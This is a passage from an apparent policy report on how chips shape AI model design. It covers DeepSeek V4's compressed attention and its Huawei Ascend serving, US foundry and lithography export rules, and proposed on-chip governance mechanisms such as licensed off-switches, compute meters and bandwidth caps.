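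In compressed sparse attention, the model merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. A small scoring step, called the indexer, compares the current token with every entry, and V4-Pro attends only to the 1,024 that score highest. In heavily compressed attention, each entry covers 128 tokens and the model attends to all of them. A text of a million tokens produces 250,000 entries in a compressed sparse layer and about 7,800 in a heavily compressed layer. Both kinds of layer also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

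The savings in memory follow from these numbers. Each entry has 512 numbers, of which 448 take one byte and 64 take two, so it occupies 576 bytes. A sparse layer therefore stores 144 bytes per token, plus 16 for the indexer, and a heavily compressed layer stores 4.5. V4-Pro has 61 layers, about half of each kind, which gives

30 × 160 + 31 × 4.5 ≈ 4,940 bytes per token

V4-Pro's KV cache takes about 4.9 GB for a million tokens, compared with 70 GB for V3 at 16-bit precision. DeepSeek says the model needs 10 per cent of the cache and 27 per cent of the calculations per token that V3.2, its immediate predecessor, needed.

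DeepSeek introduced 4-bit numbers only in the later stages of training. The software keeps a 32-bit master copy of each expert's weights, rounds it to MXFP4, and converts the result to FP8 for the calculations. The conversion to FP8 loses no information, because FP8's wider range can cover the differences between the scales of neighbouring blocks. Training then updates the 32-bit copy as if no rounding had taken place. The model learns to work with rounded weights, and DeepSeek could reuse its existing FP8 training software. The indexer also compares queries and keys in 4 bits.

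To hide communication delays, DeepSeek divides the experts in each layer into small groups, or waves. While the chips calculate one wave, they send tokens for the next and return results from those already finished. Whether this hides all the communication depends on the ratio of arithmetic to data. For one token, an expert in V4-Pro does

6 × 7,168 × 3,072 = 132 million calculations

and the chips exchange 3 × 7,168 = 21,504 bytes, or one byte for every 6,144 calculations. A chip that does 6.1 trillion calculations per second therefore needs links of 1 GB per second. The table applies this ratio to several chips at their rated 8-bit speeds. The Ascend figures are those Huawei announced in 2025, and they assume that its 2 TB per second counts both directions.

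| Chip | 8-bit calculations (trillion per second) | Link speed needed (GB per second) | Fast links, one direction (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 1,979 | 322 | 200 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 322 | 450 |
| H20 | 296 | 48 | 450 |
| Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 163 | 1,000 |

The calculation shows that V4's communication does not favour Ascend over an unrestricted NVIDIA chip, because both have enough bandwidth, though it leaves out the fixed delay of each exchange. DeepSeek advises chipmakers against adding bandwidth beyond this point, although fast links are the main attraction of Huawei's supernodes.

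### What the design owes to Ascend

DeepSeek's engineers justify the new attention mechanism by the resources needed to process long texts, which are a problem on every accelerator. They link Ascend to the communication scheme, which they tested on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. It ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as versions that did not merge communication and calculation, and up to 1.96 times as fast in tasks that needed quick replies. The scheme changes the implementation rather than the architecture, and DeepSeek at first published only the CUDA version.

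Their other requests are to chipmakers in general. They ask for enough power to run arithmetic, memory and links at full load at the same time, and for faster signals between chips. They also propose replacing the function that each expert applies between its matrix multiplications with one that needs no exponentials or division, so that the matrix units don't have to wait for it. This would be a small change to the architecture to suit the hardware, but V4 still uses the usual function.

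V4 also drops V3's limit on how many servers a token's experts could be spread across. To keep training efficient without that limit, DeepSeek reorganised how it divided the work among chips. Better software thus let the company undo an architectural compromise within two years.

DeepSeek clearly worked with Huawei before releasing V4, and Shan and colleagues describe the model as "co-designed in part for Huawei Ascend inference". The Ascend 950's support for MXFP4 also suits the model. But DeepSeek probably didn't shape the architecture mainly around Huawei's chips, because V4 runs well on NVIDIA's too. The compressed cache and 4-bit experts also save memory on NVIDIA's chips, where the two most popular open-source serving programs ran V4 on the first day. By June, NVIDIA's GB300 system had the best results in Shan and colleagues' public tests, though they had not yet published a direct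 comparison with Ascend.

### Serving on Huawei, training on NVIDIA

DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it used to train V4. Huawei said its processors did part of the training. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which relays a Reuters report, specifies that this was part of the training of V4-Flash. The split between Huawei and NVIDIA chips is unknown (Quartz, 2026).

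DeepSeek's technical report suggests, but does not prove, that a substantial part of the training ran on NVIDIA chips. Its description of how the engineers made training reproducible refers to streaming multiprocessors, NVIDIA's name for the processor blocks in its GPUs. The engineers also checked their kernels against versions written in CUDA.

In June 2026 a group that included Huawei said it had post-trained V4-Pro, adjusting all its weights, on more than 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the claim to the Shenzhen government. DeepSeek had already trained the model, which was a much larger job. At six calculations per token for each weight used, the first training stage, on 33 trillion tokens, took about 10^25 calculations. A thousand of these chips, running at 30 per cent of their rated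 16-bit speed, would need about 16 months to do that.

Feng (2026) writes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded at serving models but struggle with training. Chow and Chen add in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that the most advanced Chinese models still depend on American chips for training. Huawei has trained its own large models on Ascend chips, but few leading developers have done the same.

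Even serving V4 strained the supply of chips. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for V4 Pro as for V4 Flash, although Pro uses less than four times as many weights per token. It blamed Pro's price on a shortage of high-end computing capacity and expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei delivered Ascend 950 supernodes in large numbers.

The model also increased demand for the hardware. Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei about new orders within days of V4's release. A popular model that ran well on Ascend chips gave private companies a reason to buy them, which official advice alone had not done.

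### Same-day support and incompatible platforms

Chipmakers other than NVIDIA now try to support important models on the day of release. When the Chinese company SenseTime released SenseNova Loop-9B on 17 November 2026, more than ten chipmakers had already adapted their software to it, including Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and Biren, according to the state newspaper Global Times. Shan and colleagues recall that only NVIDIA's software worked on the first day for DeepSeek's earlier V3 and R1 models.

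Same-day support shows that a model runs, but gives little indication of its speed or reliability. Every chipmaker must also repeat much of the same work to provide it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, complains that Chinese chip designs and software remain relatively closed, which makes it expensive for companies to move models between them. A purchasing rule that requires Chinese chips doesn't solve this problem, because it specifies where a chip comes from rather than what programs it can run. In that respect, the Chinese rules are much weaker than the US Air Force's processor standard, which let different suppliers' computers run the same software.

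Zhipu, another Chinese developer, said its GLM-5.3-Flash model ran entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips during a trial before its formal release and processed 62 trillion tokens. The trial was large, equal to about three hours of China's total AI use at the June 2026 rate. The newspaper also cites it as an example of training on domestic chips, but Zhipu's statement describes serving a finished model.

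DeepSeek has begun to share the work of moving models to Ascend. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for several of its software libraries. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, interpret this as an exchange in which Huawei provides chips that DeepSeek cannot buy elsewhere, and DeepSeek provides demanding models and the engineering to run them. In December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Other developers can build on this code, so the next model should take less work to move.

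### One family of architectures

If the purchasing rules were leading Chinese developers to different designs, Chinese and American models should be growing less similar. The table compares several open mixture-of-experts models, using figures mostly from Zuo and colleagues.

| Model | Developer | Weights (billion) | Used per token (billion) | Experts per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | Databricks, US | 132 | 36 | 16 |
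| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, US | 400 | 17 | 128 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba, China | 235 | 22 | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 671 | 37 | 256 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei, China | 718 | 39 | 256 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | 1,600 | 49 | 384 |

The models vary in size, but they are all Transformers with the same basic kind of expert layer. Huawei's Pangu is the most informative case because Huawei trained it on Ascend chips and could have chosen any architecture that suited them. Pangu is still very close to DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on NVIDIA's H800s. Huawei may have copied a successful design, but using Ascend chips did not lead it to a different one.

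V4 also borrows from abroad. Two of its techniques come from OpenAI's open models. One lets attention heads ignore the text when nothing in it is relevant, and the other limits extreme values inside the experts. All its attention heads share one set of keys and values, an idea from a 2019 paper by Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors. Mistral, in turn, uses DeepSeek's latent attention. But American companies keep the architectures of their best models secret, so outsiders cannot compare the full range of designs.

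Ascend did influence the architecture of at least one model. In 2025 Huawei published a smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE, that divides its experts into groups on different chips and makes every token use the same number of experts from each group, so that no chip has to wait for an overloaded one. Huawei tuned the model for Ascend, but the same rule would balance the load on GPUs, and it is a smaller architectural change than switching between attention and Mamba-2.

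The variety of Chinese chips may even discourage unusual model designs. A developer whose model has to run on ten domestic platforms, and on NVIDIA's chips for users abroad, can't rely on a feature that only one of them has. Large matrix multiplications are the safest choice because every platform handles them well.

A developer that built only for Ascend would be freer to exploit the chip's peculiarities. DeepSeek may become such a developer. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese press report about the company's next model, based on unnamed industry sources, and Shan and Patel predict that DeepSeek will mainly use Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. But Ascend's matrix cores, like NVIDIA's, are by far its fastest circuits, so even a developer building only for Ascend would have good reason to keep using a Transformer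 or a close relative.

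## Control over who may have an advanced chip made

Huawei can design an accelerator for Chinese AI models, but it needs a foundry to make the chip. NVIDIA, Google and Amazon also need foundries, because none of them owns a plant that makes advanced processors. A government can therefore restrict chip designers by telling foundries whom to serve, or restrict the foundries by withholding the machines they need, and the United States has done both.

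### From a design to a finished chip

A design team finishes its work by sending the foundry a file that describes the shapes on every layer of the chip, a step engineers call the tape-out. A mask maker then turns each layer into a photomask, a plate that carries its pattern. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, and a full set can cost more than $10 million, so few start-ups can afford a second attempt.

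Lithography machines project the mask patterns onto a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across, and other machines etch the patterns and add materials. This takes about three months. The foundry then tests the wafer and cuts it into chips, called dies. The foundry or a specialist packager mounts the dies on a base alongside any high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and tests the result.

A designer can't easily switch foundries, because each chip layout follows the rules of one foundry's process. Switching means redrawing much of the chip and paying for new masks. TSMC makes the main accelerators of NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Cerebras. Outside China, Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives.

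### TSMC's dies in Huawei's accelerators

In 2020 the United States barred foundries that use American technology from making Huawei's designs, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. The legal basis was the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that such rules can cover foreign goods with no American parts if they are the direct product of American technology, software or essential plant equipment. TSMC's plants use American equipment, so the United States can regulate what they make in Taiwan.

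In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor die that TSMC had made. TSMC told the American and Taiwanese governments. According to press reports, it also stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later cited government officials who believed that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's next model, the 910C, uses two of them, so the supply would have been enough for about a million accelerators. That is five times the number an American official said Huawei could make in 2025.

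### The January 2025 foundry rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how a customer could deceive a foundry. Since 2023 officials had treated an order for a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign, but chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and pay a packager to combine it with others. Some contracts prevented foundries from studying a customer's design file, and even with the file a foundry could have trouble telling how fast the chip would be.

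The Bureau therefore based the new rule on facts that manufacturers can check. They must presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one is a controlled data-centre accelerator. The same presumption applies to any chip with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon. Without evidence to overcome the presumption, the manufacturer needs the same licence as for a real accelerator. The rule allowed four kinds of evidence:

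| Who vouches for the chip | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Approved designer | US officials have vetted the company and put it on a list |
| Authorised designer | Headquarters in Taiwan or a group of mostly allied countries, no Chinese parent, and quarterly reports through the foundry |
| Foundry that packages the chip itself | Packaging outside China, and a transistor count below the limit |
| Approved packager | A transistor count below the limit |

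The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Manufacturers estimate the count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, so they don't need the design file.

The original lists named 33 designers and 24 packagers. The designers include NVIDIA, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet and Cerebras, and companies not known for AI chips, such as Boeing. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China are ineligible. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that the Bureau also put 16 companies, including Sophgo, on its Entity List, which restricts what others may supply to the companies on it.

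### The November 2026 changes

The original rule would have ended authorised status in April 2026 for companies that had not applied for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. A company keeps the status for only 180 days after applying, so one that applies on the last day will lose it on 29 June 2027 unless officials have approved it by then. The Bureau expected the extension to add only about 20 approved designers.

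The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the rule for foundries from 19 November and also restricts rented computing. A chip's transistor count no longer helps a designer that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, certain countries. These include China, Russia, Israel and the five countries that the rule newly identifies as diversion risks (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). According to National Law Review, these designers generally need to be approved or authorised, and most can't be authorised because of where they are based.

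The second change applies to chips that actually exceed the performance limits. If the designer of such a chip is neither approved nor authorised, foundries and packagers now need a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight highlight Israel, whose designers don't qualify for authorised status and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes the same two changes.

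TSMC reacted quickly. Sources in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) say it is halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtain American licences. Chinese designers will mostly have to use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. This severely limits accelerators. NVIDIA's largest 28-nanometre GPU, from 2015, had 8 billion transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion.

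The effects may extend well beyond AI, because phones, televisions and cars also use 16-nanometre chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held shipments for designers outside China while it checked their compliance. An unnamed source expected delays for many developers and harm to start-ups in several Asian countries. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) says that TSMC had not confirmed the pause, and nobody has published how many shipments it affected.

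### Lithography machines

Governments can also restrict the machines that foundries use. The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good conditions. Immersion machines shine deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a film of water and have an aperture of 1.35, so they can print features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have an aperture of 0.33, which reduces the feature size to about 12 nanometres.

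A foundry with only immersion machines can still make finer patterns by dividing a layer among several exposures, or by repeatedly adding and etching material. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way. But each extra step takes time and can introduce defects, especially if the patterns don't line up.

ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld the licence ASML needed to send one to SMIC, China's leading foundry. The restrictions later spread to immersion machines. Japan, home of ASML's rivals Nikon and Canon, began restricting their export in July 2023. The Netherlands restricted ASML's more advanced models that September and added older ones a year later. American officials extended their equipment limits in October 2023, apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese ones, according to Mondaq's *Higher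 Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 the United States added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List.

These controls still let a Chinese company buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to a more advanced one. The MATCH Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would therefore apply controls to whole companies, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker ChangXin. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that the bill would cover immersion lithography and advanced etching tools. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar restrictions, after which the US government could use the foreign direct product rule to restrict their companies itself.

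Congressional leaders have agreed to add the MATCH Act to the same pending defence bill as the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reports that the revised text still provides for negotiations with allies before the United States acts alone. It also replaces a ban on servicing restricted machines already in China with a requirement for American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, so the Dutch government has a commercial reason to resist.

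### What China can make without the newest machines

Since 2023, SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones without using extreme ultraviolet machines. In December 2025 TechInsights identified a more advanced SMIC process in a Huawei phone, though it was less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Reuters reported the same month that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for it to do so.

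The number of accelerators depends heavily on yield, the share of dies that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield for the 910C had reached almost 40 per cent, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910B's size, roughly 665 square millimetres. A yield of 40 per cent gives 32 working dies, enough for 16 accelerators with two dies each. At 20 per cent, the same wafer would supply eight accelerators.

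Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes its yields, so figures for 2026 rely on leaks and on Huawei's own plans. Huawei's target of about 750,000 Ascend 950PR accelerators isn't enough to work out how many wafers SMIC would need. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to have up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, but that total included dies already in stock. Some of the chips Huawei sells may come from this earlier supply rather than new Chinese production. A shortage of HBM could also leave Huawei with finished dies it can't use.

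Low yields favour smaller dies. In a simple model where defects fall at random,

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area)

If a die of 665 square millimetres has a yield of 40 per cent, a die half that size has a yield of 63 per cent. By using the smaller dies, a designer gets over 50 per cent more working silicon from the same wafer but has to connect more dies. Lithography controls therefore give Chinese designers another reason to rely on fast links, as Huawei does in its supernodes.

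### What the foundry rules select

The foundry rules determine who may order a chip and, for some designers, how large it may be. The table shows the total silicon area needed to reach 30 billion transistors, based on published estimates of TSMC's transistor densities.

| Process | Transistors per square millimetre (million) | Area at 30 billion (square millimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 | 1,034 |
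| 7 nm | 91 | 330 |
| 5 nm | 138 | 217 |

A lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so any ordinary 16-nanometre die falls below the transistor limit. At 5 nanometres, a phone processor also falls below it, but a large GPU doesn't. Every transistor counts equally, whether it belongs to a matrix unit, memory or a circuit for some other kind of AI.

This makes the transistor count a poor guide to unusual accelerators. Groq's first chip has 26.8 billion transistors and no HBM, but its TPP, the official measure of a chip's speed, is 6,000. NVIDIA's A100 has twice as many transistors and a TPP of only 4,992. A packager could truthfully report that the Groq chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, although its TPP is above the 4,800 threshold. The chip would still be subject to the performance limits, but the foundry would get no warning of this from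 the transistor count.

An approved designer can order a chip for Transformers, a neuromorphic processor or anything else, because the rules don't depend on which models the chip will run.

### Adding a design condition: reasoning from the rules

Officials could in theory approve a designer only if its chips favoured certain architectures. Neither the 2025 rule nor the 2026 one sets such a condition, so any account of how it might work is inferred from those rules, not from any government's plan.

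Officials would first need a property they could measure. They could set a maximum ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, whereas "suitable for recurrent networks" is too vague. If the limit were 100 calculations per byte, NVIDIA's H100, at 295, would fail, as would the current chips of AMD and Google. The H20, at 37, and Groq's chip, at 2.4, would pass.

NVIDIA could comply by disabling about two-thirds of the H100's matrix units. Like the H20, the resulting chip would train models more slowly but still run Transformers well. The rule would therefore probably reduce the amount of AI computing more than it would change AI architectures.

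A more precise condition might require fast circuits for a particular alternative, such as the parallel scan in the original Mamba. Because chips take years to develop, officials would have to predict years ahead which architectures deserved support. Mamba's inventors replaced that scan with matrix multiplications within about six months.

The procedure would also need to change, because officials approve companies, not individual chips. An applicant must already keep its statements to the Bureau up to date, and officials can suspend or revoke its approval. Officials could add a promise about future designs to the application. To enforce that promise, they would need a certificate for each tape-out and tests of the finished chip, since the Bureau says performance is hard to judge from a design file. Foundries already report product names and quantities every quarter, but only for authorised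 designers.

The interagency End-User Review Committee, which decides on approvals, would be the obvious body to impose the condition. Its existing criteria concern compliance, ownership and the risk of diversion. The export control law allows restrictions for national security and foreign policy, so a preference for one architecture would have to be justified on those grounds. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law gives the Bureau authority for every part of the related November rule, and notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule's drafting. Congress could settle the matter with a new law.

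Export law also wouldn't cover some chips, such as an accelerator made and packaged in Arizona for an American data centre. Taiwan could set conditions for TSMC's plants on its territory, and TSMC could write conditions into its contracts, but either step would risk sending customers to Samsung or Intel. The Dutch government is in an even weaker position, because ASML sells machines to foundries and doesn't see the designs they print.

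### Why start-ups might suffer first

Even without a design condition, approval is easier for established companies. When officials drew up the first list, they considered whether a company had a long history of buying advanced chips, how much it traded and whether it had complied with export controls, and they apply the same factors to new applicants. A company with credible plans but no products may apply, but it has little record to show. The original list included Cerebras but not Groq or Etched. An unusual architecture therefore does not disqualify a company, though Cerebras had already sold several generations of its processor.

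The paperwork may be a minor burden. The Bureau estimated that the 2025 rule would lead to 1,704 additional submissions taking 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. Waiting is a more serious burden. If officials question a start-up's only chip design, the company may run out of money before it can deliver anything, whereas NVIDIA can sell other products.

Start-ups in allied countries have some protection. A small experimental 100-square-millimetre die at 7 nanometres has about 9 billion transistors, few enough for a foundry or approved packager to vouch for it. A new architecture can therefore reach the prototype stage without its designer being approved. The difficulty comes when the company needs a large chip to compete with GPUs.

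An Israeli or Singaporean start-up no longer has that option. NextSilicon, an Israeli company, designs an accelerator called Maverick-2 that rearranges its circuits to suit the program it is running. The chip has 54 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC manufactures it on a 5-nanometre process. Unless NextSilicon has obtained approval, TSMC must presume that the chip is a controlled accelerator, regardless of how well it runs Transformers.

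A company could get around the problem by working with an approved designer such as Broadcom or Marvell, which already develop custom chips for other companies. The designer would have to take responsibility for the design and vouch for its performance. It would charge for this, and it might prefer customers who want matrix units like those it has built before.

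## Rules built into the chip: workload limits, metering and location checks

The foundry rules determine who may order an advanced chip, but they don't control what its owner later runs on it. A manufacturer can build limits on what owners run into the product. NVIDIA did so in 2021, when it sold graphics cards that performed one calculation at half speed.

### NVIDIA's limit on Ethereum mining

In February 2021 NVIDIA released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for video games with a list price of $329, and limited how fast it could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned new coins by repeating a fixed procedure that graphics cards do well, and they were buying up cards that NVIDIA had meant for gamers. The card's driver, the software that controls it, checked for characteristic features of the Ethereum procedure. When it found them, it cut the card's mining speed from about 50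 million attempts per second to about 25 million. Games still ran at full speed.

NVIDIA also began selling mining cards that could not drive a display. These brought in about $550 million over the following financial year, so the limit helped NVIDIA charge miners and gamers separately as well as protect supplies for gamers.

NVIDIA's first limit on mining lasted about three weeks before the company accidentally released software that disabled it. From May 2021, NVIDIA put a revised version into most of its new gaming cards. Miners had recovered about 70 per cent of full speed by August and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum ended mining that September.

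The limit's effect on prices is hard to see. According to the German website 3DCenter, shops charged about three times the list price for NVIDIA's newest cards in May 2021 and about one and a half times in July. But China was shutting down its mining industry at the same time, and prices rose again in the autumn.

Ethereum mining was easy to single out because every miner had to perform exactly the same procedure, or the network would reject the result. An AI developer can reorder, approximate or rewrite a model's arithmetic and still have a useful model. NVIDIA's limit also left the chip at full speed unless the driver recognised mining. Several proposals for AI chips reverse this default, so that a chip works at full speed only with a valid licence.

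### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The most general design comes from Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research agency ARIA. They would seal each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all data and instructions passing in either direction. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a circuit erases the secret key the device uses to sign its statements. The circuit can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

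The guarantee processor issues signed receipts for the chip's work. Suppose three chips certify that they used 2, 3 and 4 units of computation on the same result. Another guarantee processor can add these up and certify only that the result took fewer than 10 units, which hides how the owner divided the work. An owner can also use receipts to prove that it did not train a forbidden model, by showing that other work took up the whole capacity of its data centre.

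Owners could use the receipts to prove what they have done. Alternatively, one or more governments could install rules that the guarantee processor enforces. The processor might block the chip unless it received a firmware update every three months, and changing the rules might require signatures from several states.

Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to directly controlling which architectures get built. Petrie and colleagues suggest that such a device could certify a model's architecture, or stop developers from training especially risky types of model beyond a low limit. Attention would be easy to find in an accurate record of undisguised operations, because it consists of two large matrix products with a softmax between them. But a developer could hide an architecture by rearranging the computation. A Mamba-2 layer, for example, gives the same results whether the chip runs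 it as a recurrence or as a matrix product that looks much like attention. A rule about operations would therefore miss some models and flag others by mistake.

The device also can't determine what people do with a result. Searching a program for security flaws takes the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues think that early versions would also need physical inspections, which would require a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

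All traffic in and out of the chip would pass through the guarantee processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that nobody has published a measurement of how much this would slow the chip down. Any delay would most affect models that exchange a lot of data between chips, such as a mixture of experts spread over many chips.

### Off-switches that need a licence

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), one of the designers of the guarantee processor proposes to spread the protection across the chip instead. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control some essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. The procedure has four steps:

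1. A block generates a random number and sends it out through the chip's owner.
2. An authority signs that number to create a licence, which is valid for this block and this request only.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. The design uses an expiring permission because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room.

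A block needs up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Someone who wanted to use the chip without permission would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie mainly considers defence against a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend, and treats protection against a state as a more ambitious goal.

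The licensing keys would be a weak point, as they were for the Clipper chip. Anyone who stole them could authorise any chip, and if every copy were lost, all the chips would eventually stop working. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and keeping backups in different places. A less severe version, which Ansari attributes to researchers at RAND, an American think tank, would reduce an unlicensed GPU to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

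An off-switch alone affects every architecture in the same way. It could steer developers only if the authority attached conditions to the licences, and the authority would then need some other way to check what the chips were running.

### Counting operations

A meter would add up the calculations a chip performs, so that a regulator could cap the total for one training run. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose halting the chip when it reaches the cap, as part of a system for pausing AI development. They considered also basing the threshold on memory traffic or links between chips, but decided these were too complex and variable to give a clear trigger. They expect better algorithms to make any fixed number obsolete, so a panel of experts would have to lower it from time to time.

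The H100 already has counters for arithmetic, memory access and link traffic. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest protection, because NVIDIA built them for debugging and software can access them.

A cap on operations favours sparse models. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. At six calculations per token for each weight used, the figures come out as follows:

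| Model | Weights used per token (billion) | Training text (trillion tokens) | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| A dense model as large as V4-Pro | 1,600 | 33 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

V4-Pro has four times as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B and was trained on twice as much text, yet its training took only a quarter of the calculations. This estimate leaves out the calculation of attention scores, which could put V4-Pro above the threshold. A dense model of the same size would use 32 times the threshold. If the threshold were a binding cap, developers would have a strong reason to use even more experts and activate fewer of them per token.

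How much computation an allowance permits also depends on how the meter counts operations. If it counts a 4-bit multiplication the same as a 16-bit one, using shorter number formats saves none of the allowance. If it weights each operation by bit length, as the American export measure does, a 4-bit multiplication uses a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. A developer can also stay under a training cap by copying the abilities of a larger model, or by letting the finished model do more computation before each answer. Ansari lists both as known loopholes.

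### Fixed groups of chips

A bandwidth cap would limit how many chips can work closely together. In the "fixed set" design, accelerators exchange data at full speed within an approved group, or pod, but very slowly with any chip outside it. Ansari mentions a proposal to set the outside limit at 1 GB per second, compared with 50 GB per second for the network cards in DeepSeek's cluster.

We can estimate the effect on architecture using a cluster of 2,048 H100s split into four pods of 512. Each pod trains a full copy of the model on different text, and after every step the pods combine their corrections to the weights. Each correction takes up two bytes. With a common method of combining them, each chip sends 1.5 times its share of the corrections. The table compares V4-Pro with a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic per token. It assumes steps of 16 million tokens and chips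 running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| | Dense, 49 billion weights | V4-Pro, 1,600 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per step | 5.8 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Corrections to combine | 98 GB | 3,200 GB |
| Time at 1 GB per second for each chip | 0.3 seconds | 9.4 seconds |

If the chips could not calculate and communicate at the same time, the cap would make each step 5 per cent longer for the dense model and 160 per cent longer for the mixture of experts. Pod size also matters, because a common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight. V4-Pro would therefore fill at least 320 H100s, while the dense model would fit on ten. A bandwidth cap thus pushes developers towards dense models, while an operation cap pushes them towards sparse ones. Imposing both would partly cancel these effects and mainly make large models more expensive.

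Developers can also avoid much of the penalty by having the pods combine their corrections less often. If they did so once every hundred steps, V4-Pro would lose less than a tenth of a second per step. This can make the trained model worse, but according to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues include fixed sets in their own plan, but Ansari quotes them as warning that such progress makes the idea "increasingly questionable" in the long run.

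### Replaying part of the training

An inspector can also check a developer's claims by repeating some of the training. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records the text used between saves. The inspector picks a few of these intervals, reruns them on trusted chips, and compares the resulting weights with those the developer saved. Repeating 1 per cent of the intervals takes about 1 per cent of the original computation.

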